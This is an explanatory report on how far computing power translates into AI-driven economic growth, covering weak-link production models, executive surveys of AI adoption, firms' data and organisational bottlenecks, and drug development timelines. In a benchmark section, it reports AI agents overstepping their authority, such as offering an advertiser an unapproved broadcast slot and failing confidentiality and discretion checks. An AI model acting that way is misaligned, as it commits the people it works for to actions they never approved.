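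The second result is less informative than it looks. No company publishes its research compute for every year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second equation and largely cancels out, so the estimate depends mainly on how the number of employees changed. The assumption is also doubtful, because other estimates suggest that OpenAI used far more compute on experiments in 2024 than on the final training of its released models. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

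Chips could limit progress even if experiments used no compute, because some methods work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a better algorithm helps only until it needs more training compute than the company has, and then ability stays the same until the company gets more chips. Past methods have worked best at large scale, but this is weaker evidence for such a limit than it seems, because developers expected to have more compute every year and so had reason to look for methods that would use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that don't need more.

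## Why the slowest tasks limit the output of the whole economy

In Restrepo's model, output keeps pace with compute because machines can do every kind of essential work. As long as people have to do some of it, even an enormous increase in what machines do may add little to total output.

Suppose a removal firm moves one household at a time. Two packers spend a day filling boxes, and two loaders spend the next day carrying them to the van. If the firm buys a machine that packs a house instantly, each move takes one day instead of two, so the firm can do twice as many. If the packers then help with loading, the four of them finish in half a day, and the firm can do four times as many moves as before. A better packing machine would not add any moves, because packing already takes no time.

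Packing and loading are complements, meaning that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other, and loading is now the weak link. Stanford economist Charles Jones has done much to bring this idea into the debate about AI. He illustrates it with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) applies the idea to computers. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

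The same reasoning explains why automation can raise pay. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are more of them today and they earn more. Jones points out that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating three-quarters of a job can make the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI can take over their whole job.

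### What unlimited software would be worth

Economists usually describe complementary tasks with a production function. For two tasks it is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, α₁ and α₂ are their weights, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, the power (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as the amount of one task grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero and the other term keeps output finite. When σ is 0.5, the function becomes 1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂. This has the same form as the removal firm example, where the time for each move is the packing time plus the loading time.

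Now suppose that some tasks, which account for a share s of all costs, become free and unlimited. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets, so the sum shrinks from 1 to 1 − s. If everyone else keeps doing what they did before, output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, the number of workers there grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Output then rises by a factor of

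(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

Packing makes up half of the removal firm's costs, so s is 0.5 and the two formulas give 2 and 4. The formula for workers who move between tasks is exact only if labour is the only input and everyone is equally good at every task. *GATE* can simulate workers who move freely or not at all. By default they move freely, which *GATE* says may give a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's effect.

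The table gives the factor by which output rises. In each range, the lower number applies if none of the freed workers move, and the higher number applies if all of them do.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of costs | 1.01 to 1.03 | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.06 to 1.08 |
| A third of costs | 1.19 to 1.78 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 3.4 to 5.1 |
| Half of costs | 1.35 to 2.7 | 2 to 4 | 8 to 16 |

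Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), so Jones told a Stanford reunion in May 2026 that unlimited software would make Americans only 2 per cent richer. That figure matches a σ of 0.5 with nobody changing jobs. If the programmers moved to other work, the gain would double to 4 per cent. The 2 per cent share may be too low, because it comes from a publishing industry category that excludes software banks and hospitals write for themselves. Even if the share were 5 per cent, unlimited software would raise GDP by only 5 to 11 per cent, depending on whether the programmers moved.

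AI companies predict something closer to the case in which AI takes over one third of the economy. About two-thirds of US GDP goes to labour, and Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti suppose that half of that share pays for work that people could do remotely on a computer. Even if AI did all of that work in unlimited amounts, output would rise by less than a fifth at a σ of 0.3, unless the people it replaced moved to other work.

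The gain from a limited amount of compute is smaller still. Suppose AI does all of this cognitive work, the amount it does grows in proportion to compute, and everything else stays fixed. At a σ of 0.5, the first tripling of compute raises output by 29 per cent, the second by 11 per cent and the third by 4 per cent. The total gain could never exceed 50 per cent, however much compute was added. Restrepo's model has no such ceiling. Two forecasters with the same figures for compute could therefore predict very different growth, depending on whether they think any essential work will remain for people.

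Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may bring its risks closer, because damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. Someone who uses an AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory needs it to be good only at hacking. If Jones is right, AI's ability in a few fields, and the compute behind it, may predict danger better than they predict economic growth.

### How much past growth came from automation

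Firms have been replacing people with machines for centuries, so economic history provides some evidence of how much weak links matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, when TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year. They assumed that σ is 0.3 and that people and machines can each do any task, though at different costs.

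Jones and Tonetti first estimated how much people had improved at their own tasks. When machines take over a task, people concentrate on fewer tasks, and because the tasks are complements, their work becomes more productive even if they get no better at anything. The labour productivity term in the standard calculation, which includes this effect, grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that firms automated about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which at a σ of 0.3 accounts for 2.4 points of that growth (1.7 divided by 0.7). That leaves −0.1 points a year for people getting better at individual tasks and for all other sources of growth.

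This is easier to believe because the official statistics already remove the effect of better education. Jones and Tonetti say that today's college graduate would probably be little better than one from 1950 at writing an essay without a computer.

Almost all TFP growth must then have come from machines getting better at the tasks they already did. Since machines' share of income was about 35 per cent, they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The calculation depends on the assumption that firms, on average, first automate the tasks with relatively high labour costs. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard is often easy for machines.

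Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker doesn't. The share of growth that economists credit to automation therefore depends on how much of this later improvement they count. If they count none of it, the share is zero. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, puts the share at around half.

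Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines' share of income, which was 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero, because they would have been doing the same limited set of tasks ever more cheaply. If new automation had stopped in 1987 instead, half of later productivity growth would have been lost in retail and software, 57 per cent in car making and 20 per cent in computer manufacturing.

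If the estimate is roughly right, faster chips raise output mainly by helping machines take on new tasks, and much less by speeding up tasks machines already do.

### Using ChatGPT to count automated tasks

No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate it. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector that people could in principle do and that firms already needed in 1950. Then they asked what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, and took a simple average.

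In private business, the share of automated tasks rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share left to people therefore fell from 67 to 19 per cent, an average of 1.7 per cent a year.

In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti call this "one heroic measurement". A language model can't look up how much of "management" machines did in 1957, so many of its answers are probably guesses. The published prompt for car making even includes an instruction to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

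The results depend heavily on these answers, and also on the choice of σ. If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed at least 57 per cent of TFP growth if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, it would have removed at least 134 per cent, so productivity would have fallen.

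### A slow acceleration and an explosion

The two economists then used their estimates to simulate a future in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, output grows, and part of the extra output funds research, which produces more ideas. Machines can take over research tasks as well as production tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones had already modelled AI as the latest form of a much older process of automation. The newer model adds machines that keep improving and a rate of automation based on history.

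In one simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people throughout the economy. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. For the next 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 per cent of them.

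The other simulation assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Real growth would run into some limit that the model leaves out. The simulated economy also starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, twice the rate the United States has averaged for 150 years.

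Whether growth explodes depends mainly on one number, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as

(people's improvement at their tasks + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

Growth eventually explodes if this value is above 1 and settles at a steady rate if it is below. With people improving by 0.5 per cent a year and output growing at 3 per cent, it is about 1 for past patterns and about 2 for the computer industry. The more exact value for past patterns is 0.95, which implies that growth would settle at 19 per cent a year, though only in the very distant future. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the approximation would give 1.3 for past patterns, and even automation at its historical pace would eventually make growth explode.

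The results have changed noticeably between versions. The first two rows below come from Jones and Tonetti's January and March drafts, and the last comes from Jones's slides for the Stanford reunion.

| Version | How much faster machines improve than people | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Extra income in 2060 if past patterns continue | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
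|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | At least 5 points a year | Essentially all | 19% | – |
| March 2026 | At least 3 points a year | 87% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May 2026 | – | – | 15% | 13% |

According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a later draft apparently lowers σ to 0.2. In the scenario where past patterns continue, growth accelerates slowly in every draft. The projection for 2040 growth in the fast scenario has changed more, rising by more than a third between March and May.

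### How well anyone knows σ

Jones and Tonetti relied on studies of how easily firms substitute machinery for workers, rather than measuring σ directly. A review of many such studies by Gechert and colleagues gives an average of 0.3, while Young found 0.4 to 0.5 and Oberfield and Raval 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the same tasks and also give them new tasks, and both changes make substitution look easier.

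These studies are weak evidence about AI. They measure how firms responded to modest changes in the relative cost of workers and machines, but forecasting AI's effect requires the value of σ when some work is nearly unlimited. Their estimates of σ also vary enough to change the forecast greatly. If AI took over a third of the economy and nobody changed jobs, output would rise by 19 per cent at a σ of 0.3 and by 158 per cent at 0.7.

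Computers provide better evidence that σ is below 1, though not of its exact value. If computing were easy to substitute for other things, its share of income would grow as its price fell. The share of US business income going to computers and related technology did rise in the late 1990s, from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, but it has since fallen to 3.0 per cent despite the enormous growth in computing. These figures predate most of the current spending on AI data centres. If the share now rises for many years, either computers are taking over new tasks or σ is higher than Jones and Tonetti think.

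Some economists assume a different value of σ. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, combine research tasks with a formula in which σ is exactly 1, so unlimited AI help with a few research tasks would make research as a whole unlimited. They chose the formula to model how far apart the ideas that firms combine should be, not to estimate σ, so this result follows from their assumption rather than from evidence.

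### Can firms get around the weak links?

Firms can reorganise their work so that weak links hold them back less. Once packing is free, the removal firm could have the machine put everything in crates on wheels, so that one person could load the van. Each move would then need less loading, and over a few years packing would seem a better substitute for loading than it did at first. Using a σ measured just after the machine arrived would therefore underestimate the machine's eventual effect.

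Jones and Tonetti's model leaves little room for this because its list of essential tasks is fixed. Firms can find new ways to do each task but can't redesign a product to need fewer of them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that in their model a new idea improves machines equally at every task, whereas real inventors have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The model also assumes that either a person or a machine does each task, and Coey thinks this may cause it to underestimate growth. A nurse or an electrician with a good AI assistant might do the bottleneck work itself faster.

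Coey also criticises the model for treating all ideas alike, with no separate process in which AI improves AI. He suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, which could directly relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

However, firms can redesign work only so far. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The effect on growth depends on how much of the economy consists of such work and whether demand for it rises with income. If 5 per cent of costs went to tasks that only people could ever do, unlimited output from all other tasks would raise total output 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3, or about 70-fold if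 everyone moved into the remaining jobs. After that, growth would slow to the pace at which people got better at those jobs.

### Faster automation

Bayesian Investor, a blogger, accepts most of the model but not its pace of automation. He thinks σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. He expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. He notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do. This is a fair objection to forecasting from past data, but his 2030 date assumes that the rapid gains in software tasks will extend to physical work, for which there is less evidence.

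Steady automation can speed up growth, depending on whether "steady" means a constant share of the tasks people still do or a constant share of all tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), point out that when tasks are complementary, automating the last ones is worth much more than automating the first. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate is a share of the tasks people still do. Suppose firms keep automating 1.7 per cent of those each year, and machines do their own tasks so well that only human work limits output. At a σ of 0.3, output per worker then grows by a constant 2.4 per cent a year. If firms instead automate one percentage point of all tasks each year, starting from the 81 per cent that machines did in 2023, growth starts at 7.5 per cent and reaches 16 per cent after ten years, because each point is a larger share of the remaining human tasks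 than the one before.

Erdil and Besiroglu simulated the effects of automation for values of σ from about 0.17 to 0.67 and concluded that slow task automation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. All their simulations assume that full automation would eventually raise output a hundredfold, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more dramatic result by modelling research in several sectors, where progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of tasks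 in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

They find that bottlenecks do not change this as long as automation advances fast enough, so they disagree with Jones and Tonetti less about whether weak links exist than about how quickly machines will take them over. The six-year result assumes fully automated software research, which nobody has achieved yet. Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate software sector in which such a feedback loop could start.

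A forecaster could test these views by tracking the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. A share that stayed near 1.7 per cent for the next few years would support the gradual path. At a σ of 0.3, a rise to 5 per cent would bring growth in output per worker to about 7 per cent a year once machines no longer limited output. Measuring the share properly would require surveys of what firms do, because asking a language model about current automation would repeat the weakest step in Jones and Tonetti's work.

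## How firms take up AI and give it their data

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). They found that 69 per cent of firms were using AI by the start of 2026, but about nine in ten executives reported that it had changed neither jobs nor productivity over the previous three years. Anyone using computing capacity to forecast AI's effects needs to know why so few firms reported a change, and whether more chips would alter that.

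### What the executives reported

The researchers added their questions to existing panels of executives run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University. The American and British executives answer without pay, and staff check their identities. Paid online surveys of executives can attract a large share of impostors.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All four |
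|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| Executives' own use, hours a week | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| No effect on jobs in past three years | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | over 90% |
| No effect on productivity in past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected productivity gain, next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Firms most often use AI to write text (41 per cent), and about 30 per cent use it to make images or video, or to process data. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use it. That doesn't show that AI made them more productive, since they may already have been more productive before they started using it.

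Among the executives, 28 per cent never used AI at work and only 7 per cent used it for more than five hours a week. In a separate survey, about 3,000 American employees averaged 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what they got done during those hours, their output would rise by only 4.5 per cent. Light use could therefore explain much of the small effect, however capable the models are.

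Executives thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29 per cent in three years, on average across all firms. In Britain, information and communications firms reported the largest gain of any sector, 0.8 per cent. Executives in the four countries expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, cut jobs by 0.7 per cent and raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. American employees expect AI to increase jobs at their firms by 0.5 per cent, whereas American executives expect it to cut them by 1.2 per cent.

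### How far to trust the answers

Executives can't observe what their firms would have produced without AI, so their figures are judgements. Nearly two-thirds of the British respondents were finance directors, who may not notice an hour saved in another department. Executives' sales forecasts have been informative but rough. Firms that expected 10 percentage points more sales growth than others grew by about 5 points more. Executives have far less experience forecasting AI's effects.

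The averages also depend on how the researchers scored the answers. Executives could choose no effect, a small one or a large one (more than 5 per cent), and the researchers counted every large effect as 7.5 per cent. A firm that expected to double its productivity would therefore count the same as one that expected a 6 per cent gain. Twelve per cent of executives expected a large gain. If their firms gained 30 per cent on average, the overall gain would be about 4.1 per cent instead of 1.4.

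Yotzov and colleagues also count robots and older kinds of machine learning as AI, and in three of the four countries they gave more weight to firms with more employees. They note that a US Census Bureau survey put the share of American businesses using AI at 18 per cent in December 2025, compared with their own figure of 78 per cent.

The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before firms had much experience with 2026's agents. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) quotes a newer figure that the Bank of England has since published from its panel. British firms now estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5 per cent over three years, up from a little under 0.3 per cent in the earlier survey. Heaton, who advises companies on technology, equates this to one extra job a month for a team that used to handle 200 a month.

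If AI had almost no effect in the months that dropped out of the three-year window, the increase means that British firms gained about 0.2 per cent in the nine months or so between the surveys, or roughly 0.3 per cent a year. The gains seem to be speeding up, but that rate was still about half the roughly 0.6 per cent a year needed to meet the firms' own forecast of 1.9 per cent over three years.

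### From a purchase to changed work

A firm that wants AI to change its work has to buy a system, connect it to the systems it already uses, check its output, reorganise jobs around it and train people to use it. More compute speeds up some of these steps and barely affects others.

| Step | What more compute speeds up | What still takes as long |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Lower prices, and less waiting when the supplier is short of chips | Budgets, security reviews, contracts |
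| Connecting | Writing the connecting software, searching records | Deciding what the AI may see and change |
| Checking | Automatic tests, and several models comparing answers | Review by a person who answers for mistakes |
| Redesigning jobs | Trying out ways of dividing work among agents | Agreeing who does what, and moving staff |
| Training staff | Tutoring and practice material | Practice itself |

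Mark Neely, who advises boards, argues in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (2026) that a lack of capability now rarely holds an organisation back. He blames approval chains, procurement rules and risk frameworks, some of which exist for good reason and others out of habit. This is his impression and he gives no data, but it fits a survey in which most firms have AI and few use it much.

The ability of the models matters most for how much checking their work needs. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents spend a simulated working day as employees, in 100 tasks covering 60 occupations, with other language models playing their colleagues. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 68 per cent of single attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once in 84 per cent of tasks but every time in only 50 per cent, so an employer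 who can't tell which attempts failed has to check them all.

Suppose an employee takes an hour to write a report. An AI drafts it in two minutes and somebody checks the draft in 15, but 32 per cent of drafts are so poor that the employee has to start again. The average report then takes 36 minutes, a saving of 40 per cent. Chips fast enough to make drafting instant would save two more minutes, while halving the failure rate would save almost ten. Compute therefore helps this firm far more if developers use it to make models reliable than if they use it to make them fast.

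AI could also do the checking, which would then use computing capacity instead of people's time. This works well for a program with automatic tests, but less well where the standard is harder to state. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade the agents' working days without the list of things to check, four of them missed more than half of the failures. Someone who knows the job has to write that list first.

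Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, found from simulations and records of real agents that agents often do worse when they are put into the roles people had, with a manager, a team and a reviewer. Information gets lost each time one agent hands work to another, agents that deliberate together tend to make the same mistakes, and checking takes up the time saved. Agents did better when they all worked from one shared record that could be inspected. A firm may therefore have to invent a new structure, and adding more agents to the old one could make the results worse.

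Firms also change their staffing slowly. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that expected to cut jobs how they would do it. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which shrinks a workforce only as fast as existing staff leave.

In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average, but some gained far more than others. Neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who would gain. Gains depended instead on skill at getting useful answers from the model, discarding poor ones and verifying the rest. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts narrowed the differences, and Anand recommends brief training together with simple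 standard procedures. The participants stood in for early-career workers, so the results may not apply to experienced staff.

### A firm's own records

Even a capable model has no information about a firm's customers, machines or past mistakes until someone gives it the firm's records. Training the next model on public text with ten times the compute wouldn't change that. The records are usually spread over email, an accounting package, shared drives and old databases that may list the same customer under different names. Some knowledge isn't recorded anywhere, such as which client expects a phone call before a price rise.

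Firms may also not be free to share the data they have. Privacy law limits what a hospital can do with patient records, and a contract may bar a manufacturer from sharing its supplier's drawings. A trade secret can lose its legal protection if its owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a firm has to vet any outside service that would receive it. More compute doesn't change these rules, but cheaper hardware could let more firms run models on their own premises, which would remove some of the risk of sending data to outsiders.

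In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much scattered records hinder an AI agent. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from documents that a real one donated, including the rules on who may see which file. Two industry experts then wrote eight tasks based on events at that company, such as assessing a product's shelf life. In half of the 192 runs, the agent received only the files that an expert picked for the task, usually nine. In the other half, it could search every file the employee could see, which in some jobs meant 775 files.

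| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Work met the criteria | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Work met the criteria when the agent had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents that found the evidence did about equally well in both settings, so the loss came from not finding it. Better models made up for some of this. Claude Opus 5 lost 6 points when it had to search, and Grok 4.6 lost 13. Searching also takes more computation, since agents needed nearly 50 per cent more steps and read almost twice as many files. Those files make prompts longer, which sharply reduces how much a chip can produce. A firm can therefore use more compute to make up for untidy records, up to a point.

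The test covered eight tasks at one company, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. On one task, agents instead did worse with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out records that explained the evidence. Swapping one expert's files for the other's also changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average.

The experiment leaves out much of what slows real firms down. Before any agent started work, the researchers put the documents in one place, decided who could see them and rewrote them so that no record matched a real person or product. A firm has to gather its documents and decide who can see them itself, and has to keep doing both as its records change.

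### Rules about what not to do

Much of what an employee knows is about limits, such as who has to approve a discount, what a customer may be told and when to wait. Working within these limits is part of what *Harder Than the Task* (2026) calls organisational difficulty, which comes from the people and activities around a job rather than from the task itself. Most AI benchmarks measure only the technical difficulty of the task.

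In one of Barres and colleagues' tasks, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent correctly updates the listings and informs the newsroom. Then it offers an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager hasn't approved, and the advertiser treats the slot as available. The agent avoided this mistake in one of three attempts. In another, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

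Across all tasks, agents passed 93 per cent of the technical checks, 70 per cent of the organisational ones and 61 per cent of those that called for discretion or fairness. Letting a model reason for longer, which uses more compute per task, led to 30 per cent fewer failures to do something required, but only 10 per cent fewer cases of doing something it should not have done. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated strongly with performance on most checks (0.87) but only weakly with keeping information confidential (0.30).

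These pass rates are low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Simulated colleagues may also behave differently from real ones. But the agents had an advantage, because everything they needed to know was somewhere in the simulated firm. In the television case, the rule was in the advertiser's contract, among the agent's own files. In a real firm, the rule might be unwritten and known only to the sales manager.

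Some unwritten knowledge leaves traces that a model can learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reviews earlier evidence that AI assistants passed the habits of the best support workers on to less skilled ones. Support work produces a written transcript of nearly everything the best workers do, while work done in meetings or on a factory floor leaves much less of a record.

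### Does organisational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. Their position differs from both scepticism about AI and the wish to protect existing institutions. They want to know which obstacles can be removed, and they criticise people who only point to obstacles. Their argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

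Kapoor and colleagues attribute the opposing view, that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, to many heads of AI companies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the earlier essay, a critic suspects that people accept the comparison with ordinary technology mainly because they want it to be true. A more modest version of the opposing view doesn't depend on superintelligence. An AI agent can help install itself in a way that electricity couldn't, because it can read a firm's files, write the software that links two databases and ask an employee what a column means. If the technology does its own installation, past delays are a poor guide to how long firms will take to adopt AI.

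Software offers the best evidence for fast change. The hundredfold rise in AI coding's share of OpenAI's research compute took only six months. British information and communications firms, which include software companies, reported more than twice the average productivity gain and expect another 2.8 per cent over the next three years. Programmers had most of the steps done before they started, because their work was already digital, its history was recorded, automatic tests checked much of it, and they could connect the tool themselves. Few other departments are in that position, and AI companies are unusually keen to use their own product.

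Use is spreading quickly outside software too. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent, and the share of executives in the British panel who never used it fell from 45 to 25 per cent. Agents are also becoming easier to set up. Those in *CoworkerBench* started the day with little more than a job title and the folder any newcomer would get. The average agent did better than professionals who worked the same days on everything except discretion, where they were level.

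Wide use of AI has so far brought gains of about half a per cent, which supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues. Heaton adds that productivity in the information sector, the one best placed to benefit, has not pulled ahead of other sectors. In their own trials, Kapoor and colleagues asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and those where success is easy to verify. Connecting AI to a firm is mostly open-ended work. Even an agent that writes perfect linking software needs someone to grant it access, and the results on discretion give that person a reason to hesitate.

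For a compute forecast, the two sides differ over whether more capable AI raises the productivity firms gain each year. Suppose today's AI could raise a firm's productivity by 10 per cent if the firm used it fully, and the firm has achieved 0.5 per cent so far. If firms close a tenth of the gap each year, next year's gain is about 1 per cent. If more compute then doubles the potential to 20 per cent, the yearly gain also doubles. But if firms can absorb only a fixed amount of change each year, next year's gain stays the same and the unused potential grows. Agents that install themselves would raise the share of the gap that firms close each year, which would strengthen the link between compute and output.

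New firms, rather than existing ones, might set the pace of change. A new firm can organise itself around AI from its first day, with its records in one place and no old jobs to redesign. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more. If such firms take customers from established ones, output could change faster than any established firm does. A survey of existing firms would miss much of that change because it can't include companies that haven't opened yet.

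## Physical work, experiments and legal permission

Even a firm organised around AI from its first day has to wait for cells to grow and for regulators to decide. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* offers a way to judge how much extra compute would help such a firm. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is what one more worker or machine adds while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

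He lists five things that can limit progress on a task even when intelligence is plentiful. Physical processes take time, so an experiment on mice can take months even if its designer is brilliant. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has many theories and too few accelerator results to choose among them. Chaotic systems can't be predicted far ahead. Some shortcuts are ruled out by laws, habits and the duty not to harm people, or by physics.

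Amodei expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first and AI to find ways around many of them later. Applying his idea to a particular task therefore requires asking what the task needs besides thinking, and whether better thinking would reduce that need or only make people start waiting for it sooner.

### A new drug from start to finish

Developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years on average, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). Researchers choose a target in the body, often a protein, and find a molecule that acts on it. They then spend years in the laboratory modifying the molecule and testing it in cells and animals. After trials in people, a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

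The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes typical figures for the trials, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* relays.

| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs that the drug works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: comparison with the alternative | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

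The next table splits a 13-year project into parts. The total and the years spent on trials fall within the published ranges, but the rest of the split, including the share spent on thinking and paperwork, is an illustrative assumption.

| Stage | Years today | Thinking and paperwork | Years left if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Laboratory and animal work | 4 | 1 | 3 |
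| Trials | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Approval | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 9 |

If thinking takes up four of the 13 years needed to develop a drug, making it instant saves 31 per cent of the time. Buying ten times as many chips after that would save nothing more. Even if thinking took up six of the 13 years, development would still take seven.

This calculation leaves out the value of better thinking. At the FDA's rates, only about one drug in 16 entering trials gets through all three phases, so companies spend most of their trial money on drugs that fail. Szalay, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step of development, for example from 30 to 24 per cent, would halve the cost of a project. The FDA's figures give a similar result, with about one drug in seven getting through if a fifth fewer failed in each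 phase.

With fewer failures, companies would also need fewer trial patients, who are often harder to find than chips. Suppose the three phases enrol 60, 300 and 1,500 people. At today's pass rates, companies would need about 9,700 volunteers for each drug that succeeds. With a fifth fewer failures, they would need about 5,500.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks delays of about a year for a drug are compatible with very fast progress. If trials and approval together took one year in the example above, the nine years left would shrink to 4.5, so better molecules could save more time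 than instant thinking does.

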